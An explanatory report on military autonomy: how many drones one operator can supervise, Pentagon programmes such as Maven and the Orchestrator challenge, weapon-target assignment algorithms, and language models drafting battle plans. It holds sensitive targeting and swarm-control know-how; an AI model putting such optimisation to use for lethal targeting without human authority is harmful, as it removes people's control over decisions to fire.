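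Defense One's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (2026) reports that all the US combatant commands use Maven, and that the Pentagon's AI chief says it has replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems. This consolidation is easier than making any radar able to guide any missile, because staff can plan with a map that is too imprecise or too slow to aim a weapon. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon appoints new Maven Smart System program director* (2026) reports that in August 2026 a Pentagon official would not say directly how far the commands had got with CJADC2.

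The Army has a separate project for its own battlefield network. It hopes to equip 11 divisions and four corps by the end of fiscal 2032, but the trade publication ExecutiveGov reports that the Army has not said which units will get the equipment in which year. GAO's *Army Modernization* (2026) calls for better schedule and cost information before the Army expands the network.

### How far the drive for numbers has got

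The Pentagon has also struggled to buy simpler elements in large numbers. In August 2023 it announced Replicator, an initiative to field thousands of cheap autonomous systems within two years. At the end of that period, the press reported that hundreds had been delivered. That was enough for experiments and some operational use, but far fewer than advocates of a disaggregated force envision.

On 30 September 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to speed up the adoption of drones and robots across the services. The Korea Times' *Pentagon creates 'Autowarcom' to expand AI and drone capabilities* describes it as part of a shift from costly conventional platforms to cheaper autonomous ones, although Hegseth said the military needed "both quality and quantity". Part of his reasoning was that Ukraine had shown the value of a system built to adapt, rather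 than of any one type of drone.

Vincent (2026), in *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that the Pentagon needs legislation from Congress to establish the command and aims to do so by 1 October 2027. Until then a team called Project Agincourt will try out ways for combat units, engineers and companies to develop equipment together. The services are also creating new military specialisms for people who will work with autonomous systems.

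## How many machines one person can supervise

If every drone needs its own pilot, a force built from thousands of cheap drones will need thousands of pilots. The alternative is supervisory control, in which a person sets goals for automated machines, watches them and steps in when needed. For example, instead of manually steering an unmanned vessel with a joystick, a sailor can tell it to patrol a stretch of coast and attend to it only when it gets stuck or finds something, which leaves time to supervise other vessels. Mitchell, Cummings and Sheridan (2005), in *Mitigation of Human Supervisory Control Wait Times through Automation Strategies*, observed that networked operations increasingly required people to supervise several processes at once.

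### Neglect time and interaction time

Fan-out is the number of machines one person can supervise without the machines' performance falling. Olsen and Goodrich derived a formula for it in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*. They imagine a robot that follows a compass heading until it meets a tree or a rock, then stops until its user gives it a new heading. Neglect time (NT) is how long the user can ignore the robot before its performance drops below an acceptable minimum. Interaction time (IT) is how long the user then needs to get it working properly again, usually spent more on thinking than on pressing buttons.

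Each robot therefore goes through a cycle that lasts NT + IT, and in each cycle it takes up IT of the user's time. Its share of the user's attention is IT / (NT + IT). Dividing the whole of the user's attention by that share gives

fan-out = (NT + IT) / IT = NT / IT + 1

The 1 stands for the robot the user is helping now, and NT / IT is the number of others the user can help before the first needs attention again. If each drone runs for nine minutes and then needs one minute of help, the fan-out is 9 / 1 + 1 = 10.

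Designers can raise fan-out by lengthening neglect time or shortening interaction time, but a change that improves one can make the other worse. In an example from Olsen and Goodrich, a robot that takes its orders in formal logic might run for a long time without help, but its user could spend so long writing the orders that nothing would be gained. A designer could also lengthen neglect time by slowing down a robot that moves among trees, since it would take longer to reach the next one. The slower robot would be fine for studying the trees but useless if the task were to get past them quickly. A fan-out figure therefore means little without a specified task and a minimum standard of performance.

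The number also depends on how much the user trusts the machines. Olsen and Goodrich point out that people who distrust a robot intervene sooner, which shortens the measured neglect time. Too much trust is more worrying for a military force, because an operator who relies too heavily on the software will check each drone less often and so appear to manage more of them.

### What waiting does to the figure

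A fan-out of ten assumes that the drones need help one after another, with no gaps and no overlaps. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, added the time that drones spend waiting. A drone waits in a queue when the operator is busy with another one, because people can solve only one complex problem at a time. It also waits when the operator has not noticed that it needs help, which can last from seconds to minutes. Overwork makes operators slower to notice problems, but so does boredom. If WT is the total waiting time for each interaction, the formula becomes

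fan-out = NT / (IT + WT) + 1

Two minutes of waiting cut the fan-out in the example from ten to 9 / (1 + 2) + 1 = 4.

This count is strict because it treats a drone's waiting time as the operator's working time. Each of the four drones would run for nine minutes, wait for two and receive help for one, so the operator would be busy for only four minutes in every 12. The lower figure limits how long the drones perform badly more than how hard the operator works. Cummings and Mitchell offer it as a more cautious upper limit, not a prediction of how many aircraft one person could control.

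With ten such drones per operator, each drone could plausibly wait about two minutes for help. The simplest queueing model gives this figure even if the operator notices every problem immediately, assuming that problems arise at random and that the times vary around the same averages. With four drones, the average wait in the queue is about 20 seconds. If queues were the only cause of waiting, the formula would settle at about six drones. For it to settle at four, the operator would also have to take more than a minute and a half, on average, to notice a problem.

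In Cummings and Mitchell's simulation, drones waited mainly because operators were slow to recognise that a drone needed attention. Each operator supervised four drones on a mission to destroy air defences. The drones flew themselves, with targets and routes planned before takeoff. The operator changed the plans when threats appeared or moved, and in some versions also gave the commands to arm and fire. An operator who was falling behind could ask to postpone a strike. The request was almost certain to succeed if made 15 minutes ahead, but never succeeded at the last moment. Moving one strike usually changed when the drone would reach its later targets.

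Including the waits reduced the predicted fan-out by up to 67%. The reduction was still 36% when the drones were automated enough that the operator only had to manage exceptions. If the simple formula had predicted ten drones, the 67% reduction would leave about three and the 36% reduction about six. The experiment always used four drones, so the results indicate how far the simple formula overestimates, but they don't show how people would perform with ten.

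All these formulas use averages, which can hide the worst moments of a battle. If an attack causes all ten drones to need help at once, and helping each one takes a minute, the last one waits nine minutes. On the destroyer with 90 seconds' warning of a missile, an officer who needs a minute for each decision has time for only one.

### Where performance starts to fall

The limit can also be based on utilisation, the share of time an operator is busy. Cummings and Mitchell cite several studies in which performance fell significantly once people were busy more than 70% of the time. In the example without waiting, each drone adds 10%, so the limit would be seven drones. The queueing model gives the same limit, since seven drones keep the operator busy 64% of the time and eight raise that to 71%. The fan-out for the same drones and operator is therefore ten, seven, six or four, depending on the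 assumptions about waiting and the definition of failure.

Machines that rarely need help can take up much less of an operator's time. *Reverse to Advance* (2026) measured how often a person had to intervene while a single robot practised four tasks, involving a disk, a mouse, a test tube and a brush. It calculated that ten such robots would occupy one operator for between 8.5% and 30.8% of the time. It did not test ten robots, and it warns that a low average does not prevent several alerts from arriving at once. It proposes pausing any robot that is waiting for help while the others carry on. That works in a laboratory, but a drone above an enemy's air defences might be shot down while it waits.

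The number of machines one person can supervise varies widely between experiments. Cummings and Mitchell list earlier simulations in which one person controlled between one and 12 aircraft, or between one and eight ground vehicles, under various levels of automation. Olsen and Wood's *Fan-out* studied people who sent simulated robots to search an area. The benefit of adding robots levelled off at about eight, according to the summary in *Crowdsourcing Swarm Manipulation Experiments* (2014). But Olsen and Wood thought the number depended heavily on the task, and the 2014 paper found some tasks where the benefit did not level off.

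When performance levels off, the cause may be something other than the operator's limited attention. Olsen and Goodrich note that if there are only two targets to reach, a third robot is useless however good its user is. Robots that all start in one corner will also get in each other's way. An experimenter who sees no benefit from a ninth drone still has to find out whether the operator was overloaded or the drone had nothing to do.

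*Plan or not* (2014) isolates the effect of automation better because it compared robots with and without the ability to plan on the same kind of task, an urban search and rescue mission. Participants solved puzzles while working with a robot, which showed how much attention they had to spare. The fan-out was 2.30 with planning and 1.66 without, meaning the robot took up about 43% of a participant's time instead of 60%. Even with this improvement, one person could in practice supervise one robot comfortably and a second only with difficulty.

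The number of machines one person can supervise also depends on the type of help the machines need. In pilot studies for *FleetScape* (2026), a mixed-reality display for supervising drones on inspection work, each drone needed attention about every 263 seconds. Sending a recharged drone back up took the operator about five seconds, taking manual control after a collision warning or the loss of GPS took about 38, and replanning a route took about 51. Half of the interactions were takeoffs, which puts the fan-out between nine and 12. The other interactions took at least seven times as long as a takeoff, so the average interaction would take longer without takeoffs.

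People may also feel strained before their performance drops. In *From One to Many* (2024), participants found a task harder as the number of active robots increased, particularly in longer sessions. A military operator's session may last a whole watch.

### One person and a hundred vehicles

DARPA's OFFensive Swarm-Enabled Tactics programme (OFFSET) planned for far larger numbers, with teams of up to 250 air and ground robots. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023), which covers one of the systems tested in the programme, describes field experiments about every six months, most of them outdoors at urban training ranges. By the sixth, the researchers were asking whether one operator could command more than 150 vehicles in tactical manoeuvres.

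The operator of such a swarm sets objectives for the mission, and the vehicles work out their own routes. *Ergodic Specifications for Flexible Swarm Control* (2020) describes a method that researchers tried in the third OFFSET experiment. The operator marks areas of interest on a touch-sensitive tablet. Software on each vehicle compares where the swarm has spent its time with where the operator wants it to look, and steers the vehicle to reduce the difference. The vehicles coordinate by radio, and at worst each one searches as well as it would alone. The researchers hoped that this would free the operator for other work, but they had not yet tested the mental load.

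The robotics researcher Julie Adams and her colleagues studied the supervisor's workload in *Can a single human supervise a swarm of 100 heterogeneous robots?* (2023). According to *GURU* (2026), a paper on software for supervising complex operations, they found that one person could supervise 100 robots of different kinds, but that the measured workload repeatedly crossed the threshold for overload. A minute of overload may do no harm while the swarm crosses empty ground, but an operator who is overloaded when deciding whether a vehicle may fire could approve an attack on the wrong building.

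If the operator had dealt with the robots one by one, then by the simple formula each would have had to run for 99 minutes for every minute of help. Applying the formula to groups is more realistic. If each group runs for nine minutes for every minute of help, the fan-out is ten groups, whether a group contains two vehicles or 50.

Grouping helps much less with problems that affect only one vehicle. If each of 100 vehicles gets stuck or reports something doubtful once an hour, and the operator needs 30 seconds to deal with each problem, that takes 50 minutes of every hour. The operator is then at 83% utilisation, not counting the time needed to give the swarm new objectives.

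Decisions to fire can create the same problem. In October 2026 DARPA tested four robotic ground vehicles at Fort Knox in Kentucky. One scouted ahead, others moved up to cover it, and the last checked the result of a simulated rocket attack. Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon tests pack hunting with autonomous war robots* reports that the vehicles did all the moving and detecting themselves, but a person had to approve every engagement. If each approval takes 30 seconds, one person at 70% utilisation can give 84 an hour, however many vehicles there are. Better driving software does not raise that number. A commander could get more shots approved by adding people, giving them clearer evidence about each target, or letting one approval cover several shots.

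Better displays can greatly reduce a supervisor's workload. In a DARPA contest to explore tunnels and caves, each team could have only one human supervisor. *Multi-Agent Autonomy* (2021) describes how its team built robots to work almost entirely on their own, but found at the first event that the robots sometimes reported the wrong objects in the wrong places. The supervisor could correct these reports and send robots to places worth a closer look. This workload became heavy as the fleet grew, until seemingly small improvements to the display reduced it drastically.

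### The Orchestrator challenge

The Pentagon wants software that would let one person direct a mixed group of vehicles from different manufacturers. In January 2026 its Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), which brings in commercial technology, launched the Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator challenge with the US Navy and the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, the successor to Replicator. DIU (2026) offered up to $100 million in prizes for software that turns a commander's speech, writing or touch into orders the machines can carry out. The tests get harder as the challenge goes on, and companies that fail one are eliminated.

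According to Breaking Defense's *DIU offers $100M in prizes for voice-controlled AI-enabled drone swarm ‘orchestrator’* (2026), the sample commands include telling vehicles to hold position and save their batteries unless a threat crosses a certain line. A spoken order like this could improve both terms in the fan-out formula. It shortens interaction time because it takes only a few seconds to give, and it lengthens neglect time because it covers what the vehicles should do if the situation changes. But ordinary language is less exact than the formal logic in Olsen and Goodrich's example. The software has to decide what counts as a threat, and the operator may not discover a misunderstanding until a fishing boat crosses the line and the software treats it as a threat.

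DIU's guidance also covers operators who do not realise that they have lost contact with their vehicles. To prevent "false assumptions of control", the software must show realistically which vehicles they can still reach and what the vehicles are doing on their own. Delays from this kind of unnoticed problem caused most of the performance loss in Cummings and Mitchell's simulation.

The Decoder's *Musk's companies join Pentagon competition for voice-controlled autonomous drone swarms* reports that later phases of the challenge go beyond moving vehicles to finding targets and eventually engaging them. Several defence officials told Bloomberg they were worried about generative AI in weapons and wanted to limit it to translating commands. OpenAI, which is taking part through a partner company, has reportedly accepted such a limit, while SpaceX and xAI are reportedly working on the whole project.

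The organisers planned about six months of tests. On 19 November 2026, ten months after the launch, the Pentagon announced that it had advanced the programme and would publish the results when the challenge was complete, according to Newsroom America's *Pentagon Advances Software to Let One Operator Command Mixed Drone Fleets* (2026). ExecutiveGov's *DOW's Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator Moves Ahead* reports that evaluators have tested the entries live and considered whether they reduce the operator's workload. Until the results come out, nobody outside the programme can tell how many vehicles one person handled, how often the vehicles needed help or how busy that person was. One of the sponsors, the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, is becoming part of a new task force under Special Operations Command, according to UA.News' *Pentagon incorporates DAWG into new autonomous warfare group*.

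### Comparison with human hierarchies

Delegation works in armies partly because they limit each leader's span of control, the number of people who report directly to them, usually to between three and six. That number isn't directly comparable to a swarm of 100 drones, because a subordinate such as a platoon leader is responsible for dozens of people and makes many decisions that a drone would refer to its operator.

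The fan-out formula fits human subordinates quite well. A company commander who spends ten minutes an hour on each platoon could manage 50 / 10 + 1 = 6 platoons, and fewer if their problems tended to occur at the same time. Good lieutenants also reduce the time a platoon waits for the commander's attention, because they usually know when they are in trouble and say so, whereas a drone with a faulty sensor may report that nothing is wrong.

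A hierarchy can supervise machines too, so people can still supervise a force with a low fan-out, but it is more expensive to staff. The table shows how many people it would take to supervise 1,000 drones if every commander above the operators had up to five direct subordinates.

| Drones per operator | Operators | Commanders above them | Total people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 251 | 1,251 |
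| 4 | 250 | 63 | 313 |
| 10 | 100 | 25 | 125 |
| 100 | 10 | 3 | 13 |

Most of the reduction in operators comes from the modest step from one drone per operator to four, which frees 938 people. Going from four to 100 frees only another 300. With the cautious fan-out of four, the whole force would need about as many operators as one destroyer has crew. These totals leave out relief shifts, mechanics and planners, so a real force would need several times as many people, but a navy could still find them.

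Human attention therefore does not grow with the force, but this premise supports less than it seems to. One person can supervise more machines when the machines need less help or the operator can give it faster, and a force can also add operators. This favours the weaker claim, because automation raises neglect time from seconds to minutes, and without it the 1,000 drones would need at least 1,000 operators.

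Adding operators works best when they can decide separately. Ten people who each approve 84 shots an hour can approve 840 together if every drone carries its own weapons and has its own area to search. If the drones share a few interceptors, the operators have to spend part of their time agreeing on who may fire.

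## How software assigns units to tasks and drafts plans

Software can work out almost immediately which units should fire the shared interceptors and at which targets, if someone has specified how much each target matters and how likely each weapon is to hit. Researchers call this calculation weapon-target assignment and have worked on it since the 1950s, mostly using ordinary optimisation rather than machine learning.

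Drafting a whole plan is harder than assigning units to tasks because it also involves deciding where units move, in what order they act and what they will do if the enemy responds. Developers increasingly use learned models, including language models, for parts of that work.

### Assigning interceptors to missiles

When a force is defending itself, the software looks for the assignment that minimises

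Σⱼ Vⱼ × Πᵢ (1 − pᵢⱼ)^xᵢⱼ

Vⱼ is the value of whatever missile j will destroy if it gets through, and pᵢⱼ is the probability that interceptor i stops missile j. The software chooses only xᵢⱼ, which is 1 if interceptor i fires at missile j and 0 otherwise. Anything to the power 0 is 1, so an interceptor has no effect on a missile it is not firing at. Π multiplies the chances that the assigned interceptors miss, which gives the probability that the missile gets through. Σ adds up the expected damage from all the missiles. An interceptor can fire only once, so its values of xᵢⱼ can add up to at most 1.

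Suppose the destroyer has three interceptors left and two missiles are approaching. One is heading for the transport, which the staff value at 10, and the other for an escort, which they value at 6. Each interceptor has a 0.7 chance of stopping either missile. If the ship fires all three, it can divide them in four ways.

| Fired at the transport's missile | Fired at the escort's missile | Expected damage |
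|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 6.27 |
| 2 | 1 | 2.70 |
| 1 | 2 | 3.54 |
| 0 | 3 | 10.16 |

In the best plan, the two interceptors fired at the missile aimed at the transport both miss with probability 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09, which leaves an expected damage of 0.9. The missile aimed at the escort adds 6 × 0.3 = 1.8.

The software can also reach this answer by assigning one interceptor at a time, always choosing the shot that most reduces the expected damage. The first shot, at the missile heading for the transport, reduces it by 7. The second, at the missile heading for the escort, reduces it by 4.2, and the third, at the transport's missile again, reduces it by 2.1. This greedy rule, called maximum marginal return, always finds the best plan when the interceptors are identical.

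The greedy rule can fail when the interceptors differ. Suppose the ship has one long-range interceptor, with a 0.9 chance of stopping the missile aimed at the transport and a 0.8 chance of stopping the one aimed at the escort. It also has a short-range interceptor, which has a 0.8 chance of stopping the missile aimed at the transport but cannot reach the other missile. The greedy rule fires the long-range interceptor at the missile aimed at the transport because that prevents the most expected damage. The short-range interceptor can then only be fired at the same missile, which leaves the escort unprotected and the expected damage at 6.2. Firing the long-range interceptor at the missile aimed at the escort, and the short-range one at the other, reduces the expected damage to 3.2.

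The best plan also depends on what the staff ask for. Norkin (2026), in *Probabilistic Weapon-Target Allocation Models for the Critical Infrastructure Protection*, sets out several alternatives to minimising expected damage. Applied to the three identical interceptors, they give different answers:

- If the staff want the best chance of stopping both missiles, the values drop out. Either missile can get the second interceptor, and the chance is about 64% both ways.
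- If they will accept no more than a 10% chance of losing the escort, its missile needs two interceptors and the expected damage rises to 3.54.
- If they put a price on interceptors, the software will keep the third one whenever they value it at more than the 2.1 it would save.

Choosing between these aims is a matter of command, even though the software does all the arithmetic.

The formula assumes that the ship fires everything at once. Ahuja, Kumar and colleagues (2003), in *Exact and Heuristic Algorithms for the Weapon Target Assignment Problem*, call this the static version of the problem. In the dynamic version, the ship fires some of its weapons, sees what happened and decides again. If it had time to do this, the destroyer could fire one interceptor at each missile and save the third for a missile that gets past. If both got past, it would fire at the one heading for the transport.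 This lowers the expected damage from 2.7 to about 1.8 with the same three interceptors. Early warning from the radar aircraft is therefore also useful because it can give the destroyer time to fire again.

### Why software can solve large cases

With 20 different interceptors and 20 missiles, there are 20²⁰ (roughly 10²⁶) ways to give every interceptor a target. A computer that checked a billion of these each second would need about three billion years to check them all.

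Lloyd and Witsenhausen proved in 1986 that the problem is NP-complete. Roughly, this means it is easy to calculate how good a proposed assignment is, but no known method always finds the best one without the running time growing extremely fast as the problem gets larger. Most computer scientists doubt that such a method exists, since it would also solve thousands of other equally hard problems.

NP-completeness concerns the worst cases, though, and software can solve many cases without checking every assignment. One method, branch and bound, divides the possible assignments into groups and calculates, for each group, a level below which no assignment in it can reduce the damage. If that level is higher than the damage under a plan the software has already found, the software discards the whole group. In the example with three identical interceptors, any plan that ignores the escort's missile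 results in damage of at least 6. Once the software has found the plan that results in damage of 2.7, it can discard all of those plans together.

Good bounds speed up the search for the best assignment. Ahuja and colleagues got one by assuming that every weapon is as effective against a target as the best one available. The greedy rule solves this easier problem exactly, and the real damage from surviving targets cannot be lower than its answer. They wrote in 2003 that no existing exact method could handle even 20 weapons and 20 targets. Their methods solved cases with up to 80 of each exactly and came close to the best answer for 200 of each within a few seconds. Bertsimas and Paskov (2025) report in *Solving Large-Scale Weapon Target Assignment Problems in Seconds Using Branch-Price-And-Cut* that their method can handle 10,000 weapons and targets on a laptop and finds exact answers in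 seconds to problems that used to take hours.

Norkin instead uses logarithms to turn the multiplied probabilities into a sum, then approximates the remaining curve with short straight lines. Standard commercial software can solve the resulting problem, and adding more lines makes the approximation more accurate. Andersen, Pavlikov and Toffolo (2022) describe approximations of this kind as relatively easy to solve, even for large cases.

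If a good plan is enough, simpler methods are available. The software can start with the greedy plan and keep swapping weapons between targets as long as the result improves, which would have corrected the mistake with the long-range interceptor. Evolutionary methods keep a population of plans, combine and alter the better ones, and repeat. *Fully Tensorized GPU-accelerated Multi-population Evolutionary Algorithm for Constrained Multiobjective Optimization Problems* (2025) uses one to search for plans with different trade-offs between the number of weapons fired and the chance that targets survive. For the destroyer, such a search would let the officer choose between an expected damage of 9 with one interceptor, 4.8 with two, or 2.7 with three.

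Walton argues in *Gaining Decision-Making Advantage through Force Design and Mission Integration* that a varied force needs a command system that assesses the "entire option space". Clark and colleagues likewise expect software to assess combinations exhaustively, which a human staff cannot do. No computer checks every combination in large cases, and the results above show that none needs to. The 26-element force has ten trillion possible plans, far fewer than 20²⁰. The number of combinations therefore supports the weaker claim, that officers should have software to do the calculation. It does not show that the software must be intelligent or that nobody could supervise it. An officer with the values and probabilities can work out in a minute or two what a finished assignment for a few missiles should achieve, but confirming that no better assignment exists is hard.

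### Letting the units bid

In an auction, the units assign tasks among themselves, so they don't depend on a central computer that would need up-to-date information from every unit. Each unit calculates what it could contribute to each task and bids for the one where it can contribute most. It also keeps a list of the highest known bid for every task and exchanges this list with its neighbours. If the exchange shows that a unit has been outbid, it bids for another task, and the process repeats until all the lists agree.

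In *Distributed Marginal Return*, Mammadov, Pearce and colleagues (2026) describe the best-known version, the consensus-based auction algorithm, in which each unit takes one task. The consensus-based bundle algorithm extends it to units that can carry out several tasks in sequence.

The bundle algorithm guarantees an assignment worth at least half as much as the best possible one, but only if taking on one task never makes another more valuable to the same unit. That condition fails if, for example, jamming a radar is worthwhile for a vessel only when the same vessel also makes the attack that follows. The units also need the same information about the tasks, and their messages have to get through.

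The guarantee of half the best plan's value is for the worst case, and the auction can do better. In the example with the two different interceptors, the long-range one wins the transport's missile with a bid of 9. The short-range one bids 8, loses, and can reach nothing else. The auction therefore saves 9, about 70% of the 12.8 that the best plan saves.

Mammadov and colleagues object to a different assumption, that the value of a task does not depend on who else is working on it. If three ships had one interceptor each, the standard auction would pick one winner for each missile and leave the third ship idle. In their own method, a ship bids the amount by which its interceptor would reduce the expected damage, given the interceptors already assigned. The third ship can then bid 2.1 for a second shot at the transport's missile, which would reduce the expected damage from 4.8 to 2.7.

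They prove that such savings add up when the bids are for different targets, so the ships can accept several bids at once and exchange fewer messages. This matters partly because an enemy can locate a ship by its transmissions. Each ship needs only data on its own weapons and a shared list of targets and their values. In simulations, the method found better assignments than two older methods and needed less communication.

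Markets and central optimisers overlap somewhat as ideas. In *Large-scale Task/Target Assignment for UAV Fleets*, Karaman and Inalhan distribute a standard technique for solving large optimisation problems across a fleet of drones, which then form a market for the targets.

### Human command and machine control

Clark and colleagues base their command process on this kind of bidding, which they compare to how a ride-sharing service finds a driver. Suppose the admiral wants to disable a coastal radar before the transport passes it.

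1. The admiral's staff write the task into the system, with its location, timing, priority and the risk they will accept. They also choose an estimate of how large and how effective the enemy force is.
2. The software lists the units it can reach, and the admiral decides which of them it may use.
3. Each of those units answers with its distance from the radar, its condition and what it can do. These answers are its bid.
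4. The software combines bids into groups of units with tactics for each, simulates how the groups would perform, and offers one or more courses of action.
5. The admiral picks one, or changes the task and runs the software again.
6. Orders go out, from the staff at first and perhaps later from the software. Units report back when they finish, when they cannot continue, or when something happens that the admiral asked to hear about, such as the arrival of an unexpected enemy ship.

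Clark and colleagues point out that the fifth step limits how much one commander can manage, because someone has to check each proposal against the strategy. Running the software repeatedly also uses some of the time it saves.

Clark and colleagues tested the idea in wargames before anyone had built the system, so players used a simplified stand-in that auctioned tasks in order of priority and offered three courses of action. Working in that order can repeat the greedy rule's mistake, because the most important task may get a unit that another task needed more. Players who disliked all three options could not write their own plan and had to change their orders and try again. The researchers thought this would stop players from falling back on habit, but it also means a commander who sees a better plan can get it only by guessing which orders will produce it.

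The stand-in gave each option a single score that combined its expected effectiveness with how well it matched the orders. The teams relied on this score when choosing, although it did not truly measure what the force could do. They tended to accept the proposals without much question, which Clark and colleagues attribute partly to how simple the simulated units were. When they asked why the software had included particular units, the stand-in could not answer in detail.

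Clark and colleagues consider all of this narrow AI. They would call a system general AI if it decided what tasks needed doing, wrote its own orders and approved its own plan. Such a system would take over command as well as control.

### Generating plans and simulating them

A plan has to account for future events as well as assign units to tasks. Jones, Kress and colleagues (2020) argued in *Leveraging Artificial Intelligence (AI) for Air and Missile Defense (AMD)* that armed forces had concentrated on collecting and combining data, and that the new opportunity was to use the data to develop options and predict their consequences.

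DARPA had tried this in the late 2000s with a programme called Deep Green, named after the chess computer Deep Blue. A commander would sketch a plan on a digital map, and software would convert it into a form a simulation could run. The simulation would play friendly options against enemy options to produce many possible futures. During the battle, another program would estimate which futures were becoming more likely, so that the staff could prepare for them.

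The number of possible futures grows quickly with each round of choices. Five friendly options and five enemy options make 25 combinations. If both sides choose twice more, there are 25³ = 15,625. Simulating them all at two minutes each would take about three weeks.

Engineers can train a model on the results of many earlier simulation runs or exercises until it can estimate the result of a new plan without simulating each movement. If each estimate took a hundredth of a second, estimating all 15,625 futures would take less than three minutes. A staff could then run the slow simulation on only the few most promising plans.

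Suitable training data is hard to find. According to Clark and colleagues, deep neural networks can make accurate models but need large amounts of data that closely resemble what they will encounter in use. For jamming an enemy's air-defence radars, there may be only a few recordings, some of them from imitation radars. They suggest statistical methods that need less data. They also warn that commanders will find learned models harder to trust, because nobody can easily trace a prediction back to the data behind it.

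### Language models that draft plans

The language models behind chatbots made it possible to produce a plan directly from written orders. An early military example is COA-GPT, which Vinicius Goecks and Nicholas Waytowich of the US Army's research laboratory presented in 2024. Users describe the mission, terrain and forces in words and images. The language model drafts courses of action, and the users tell it in ordinary language what to change. The researchers tested the plans in a version of the computer game StarCraft II they had adapted to represent a military operation.

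A language model can write a fluent plan that sends a vehicle further than its fuel allows, because it produces text without necessarily calculating anything. Developers can reduce this risk by having the model call other tools. It might pass a route to a mapping program, give the values and probabilities to an assignment solver, and then explain the results to the staff. *Generalized Intelligence for Tactical Decision-Making* (2025) applies a language model to dynamic weapon-target assignment. According to the paper, conventional methods usually assign interceptors first and work out their flight paths afterwards, which makes the calculation manageable but can miss better combinations of the two.

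*Architecture of an AI-Based Automated Course of Action Generation System* (Park, Shim and Kim, 2026) proposes a different technique for each stage of an army staff's work. One of the three researchers works for South Korea's defence ministry and another for its defence research agency. In their design, a language model reads the higher headquarters' order and extracts the unit's tasks, including those the order only implies. For example, an order to seize a hill may imply that the unit must first secure the road to it. Park and colleagues think this stage needs the greatest precision because every later stage builds on it.

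Simple rules can mark out the area of operations, and existing map software can overlay roads, rivers and high ground. Locating the enemy takes more guesswork. The design starts with the enemy's doctrine, which might put command posts on high ground and artillery behind ridges, and adapts it to the real terrain. Then it adds the units that sensors have detected, and a generative model estimates where the rest are. The map shows detected units with solid lines and estimated ones with dashed lines.

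The software then generates courses of action for both sides and tests several friendly ones against the enemy's most likely one. Armies currently run these tests with rule-based simulations, which Park and colleagues consider too simple for modern battles. They would train a replacement on historical battles, doctrine and the plans that officers preferred in tactical discussions. Such a model would learn the officers' preferences, so it might rate poorly the unfamiliar plans that Clark and colleagues want software to find.

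Park and colleagues have not tested the design. They argue that a fully autonomous planner is still hard to build, and that a human commander should keep the final decision in any case.

The Pentagon is already buying similar software. In March 2025 the Defense Innovation Unit gave the company Scale AI a contract for Thunderforge, which combines language models with simulation to help the staffs of large regional commands plan operations. The first users were to be the US commands for the Indo-Pacific and Europe. Park and colleagues also cite a press report that the Maven Smart System has used Anthropic's language model Claude to analyse intelligence and help prioritise targets.

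*Pentagon Launches 'Agent Network' to Advance AI-Enabled Battle Management* (Edwards, 2026) reports that the Pentagon announced Agent Network in June 2026. Its AI agents, programs that carry out several steps without waiting for instructions, continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and turn what they find into options for commanders within seconds. People keep authority over targeting decisions. The Pentagon's AI chief called it "warfighting AI at operational scale", although it had not yet gone through testing and operational evaluation.

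The process that Clark and colleagues describe starts with a commander saying what needs doing, while Agent Network can start with something the software has found. People still decide whether to attack, but the software has more influence over which options they consider.

### How wrong inputs lead to a confident plan

Every part of these systems depends on something that the software cannot work out for itself.

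| Part | Usual method | What people or data have to supply |
|---|---|---|
| Assigning weapons | Conventional optimisation | Values of the things at risk, chances of a hit, how much to hold in reserve |
| Auctioning tasks | Conventional optimisation | Accurate bids, all on the same scale |
| Reading orders | Language model | Orders that mean what they appear to mean |
| Locating unseen enemy units | Rules and learned models | Enemy doctrine, recent sightings |
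| Predicting how a plan will turn out | Rules and physics, or a learned model | Weapon performance, enemy reactions, records of similar battles |

The values are easy to get wrong. The admiral ordered that the transport be protected first. A language model could reasonably turn that into values of 10 for the transport and 6 for the escort, and a solver would then send one interceptor to defend the escort. But the admiral may have meant that the escort gets nothing until the transport is as safe as possible. In that case, all three interceptors should target the missile heading for the transport, and the solver's plan would be wrong even though it was optimal for the values it was given.

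The probabilities usually come from stored data. *A Novel Two-Staged Decision Support based Threat Evaluation and Weapon Assignment Algorithm* (2009), for example, takes them from linked libraries of threats and weapons. Suppose the library gives each interceptor a 0.7 chance of stopping the missile attacking the transport, but the enemy has modified the missile and the real chance is 0.4. The best plan is still to fire two interceptors at that missile and one at the missile attacking the escort, but the expected damage is 5.4 and the software reports 2.7. This error could mislead the admiral about a different decision, such as whether to turn the transport back.

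Multiplying the probabilities also assumes that interceptors fail independently. Two interceptors that rely on the same faulty track will probably both miss. In the worst case the second adds nothing, and the missile has a 30% chance of getting through instead of 9%.

Mistakes about the enemy can be even more damaging, because they can make the plan itself wrong. Park and colleagues warn that plans based on an inaccurate prediction of the enemy's actions may fail and put troops at greater risk. Suppose that a third missile, also aimed at something worth 10, will arrive after the first two. If the destroyer has fired all its interceptors, the total expected damage is 12.7. If it had fired one at each of the first two missiles and saved the last for the third, the total would have been 7.8. But software that accounts for only two missiles will calculate 2.7 for firing everything and 4.8 for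 holding one back, so it will recommend firing everything.

Testing plans against only the most likely enemy action causes a similar problem. One plan might succeed 80% of the time if the enemy defends forward, which is 60% likely, and 20% of the time otherwise. A more cautious plan might succeed 60% of the time in either case. The first plan does better in a simulation where the enemy defends forward, but its overall chance of success is 56%, so the cautious plan is better.

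When software searches many plans, its forecast for the best-looking one can be too optimistic even if the model has no overall bias. Suppose that 1,000 plans each have a 50% chance of success, and that the software's estimates have random, independent errors of typically about ten percentage points. The best-looking plan will appear to have a chance of around 82% because its estimate has the most favourable error. A staff that compared only three plans, with errors of the same typical size, would see about 58% for the best-looking one. An auction can go wrong in the same way, since the unit that most overestimates its chances is the most likely to win.

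Commanders can check a recommendation by changing the inputs to see whether it changes. The wargame players did some of this when they tried different estimates of the enemy's strength. Papayiannis (2022), in *A Robust Decision Making Framework for Optimal Strategy Selection in Warfare*, accounts for uncertainty about the important numbers in a combat model when calculating how to allocate forces. A plan chosen this way may do slightly worse if the best guess is correct, but it is less likely to fail badly if the guess is wrong.

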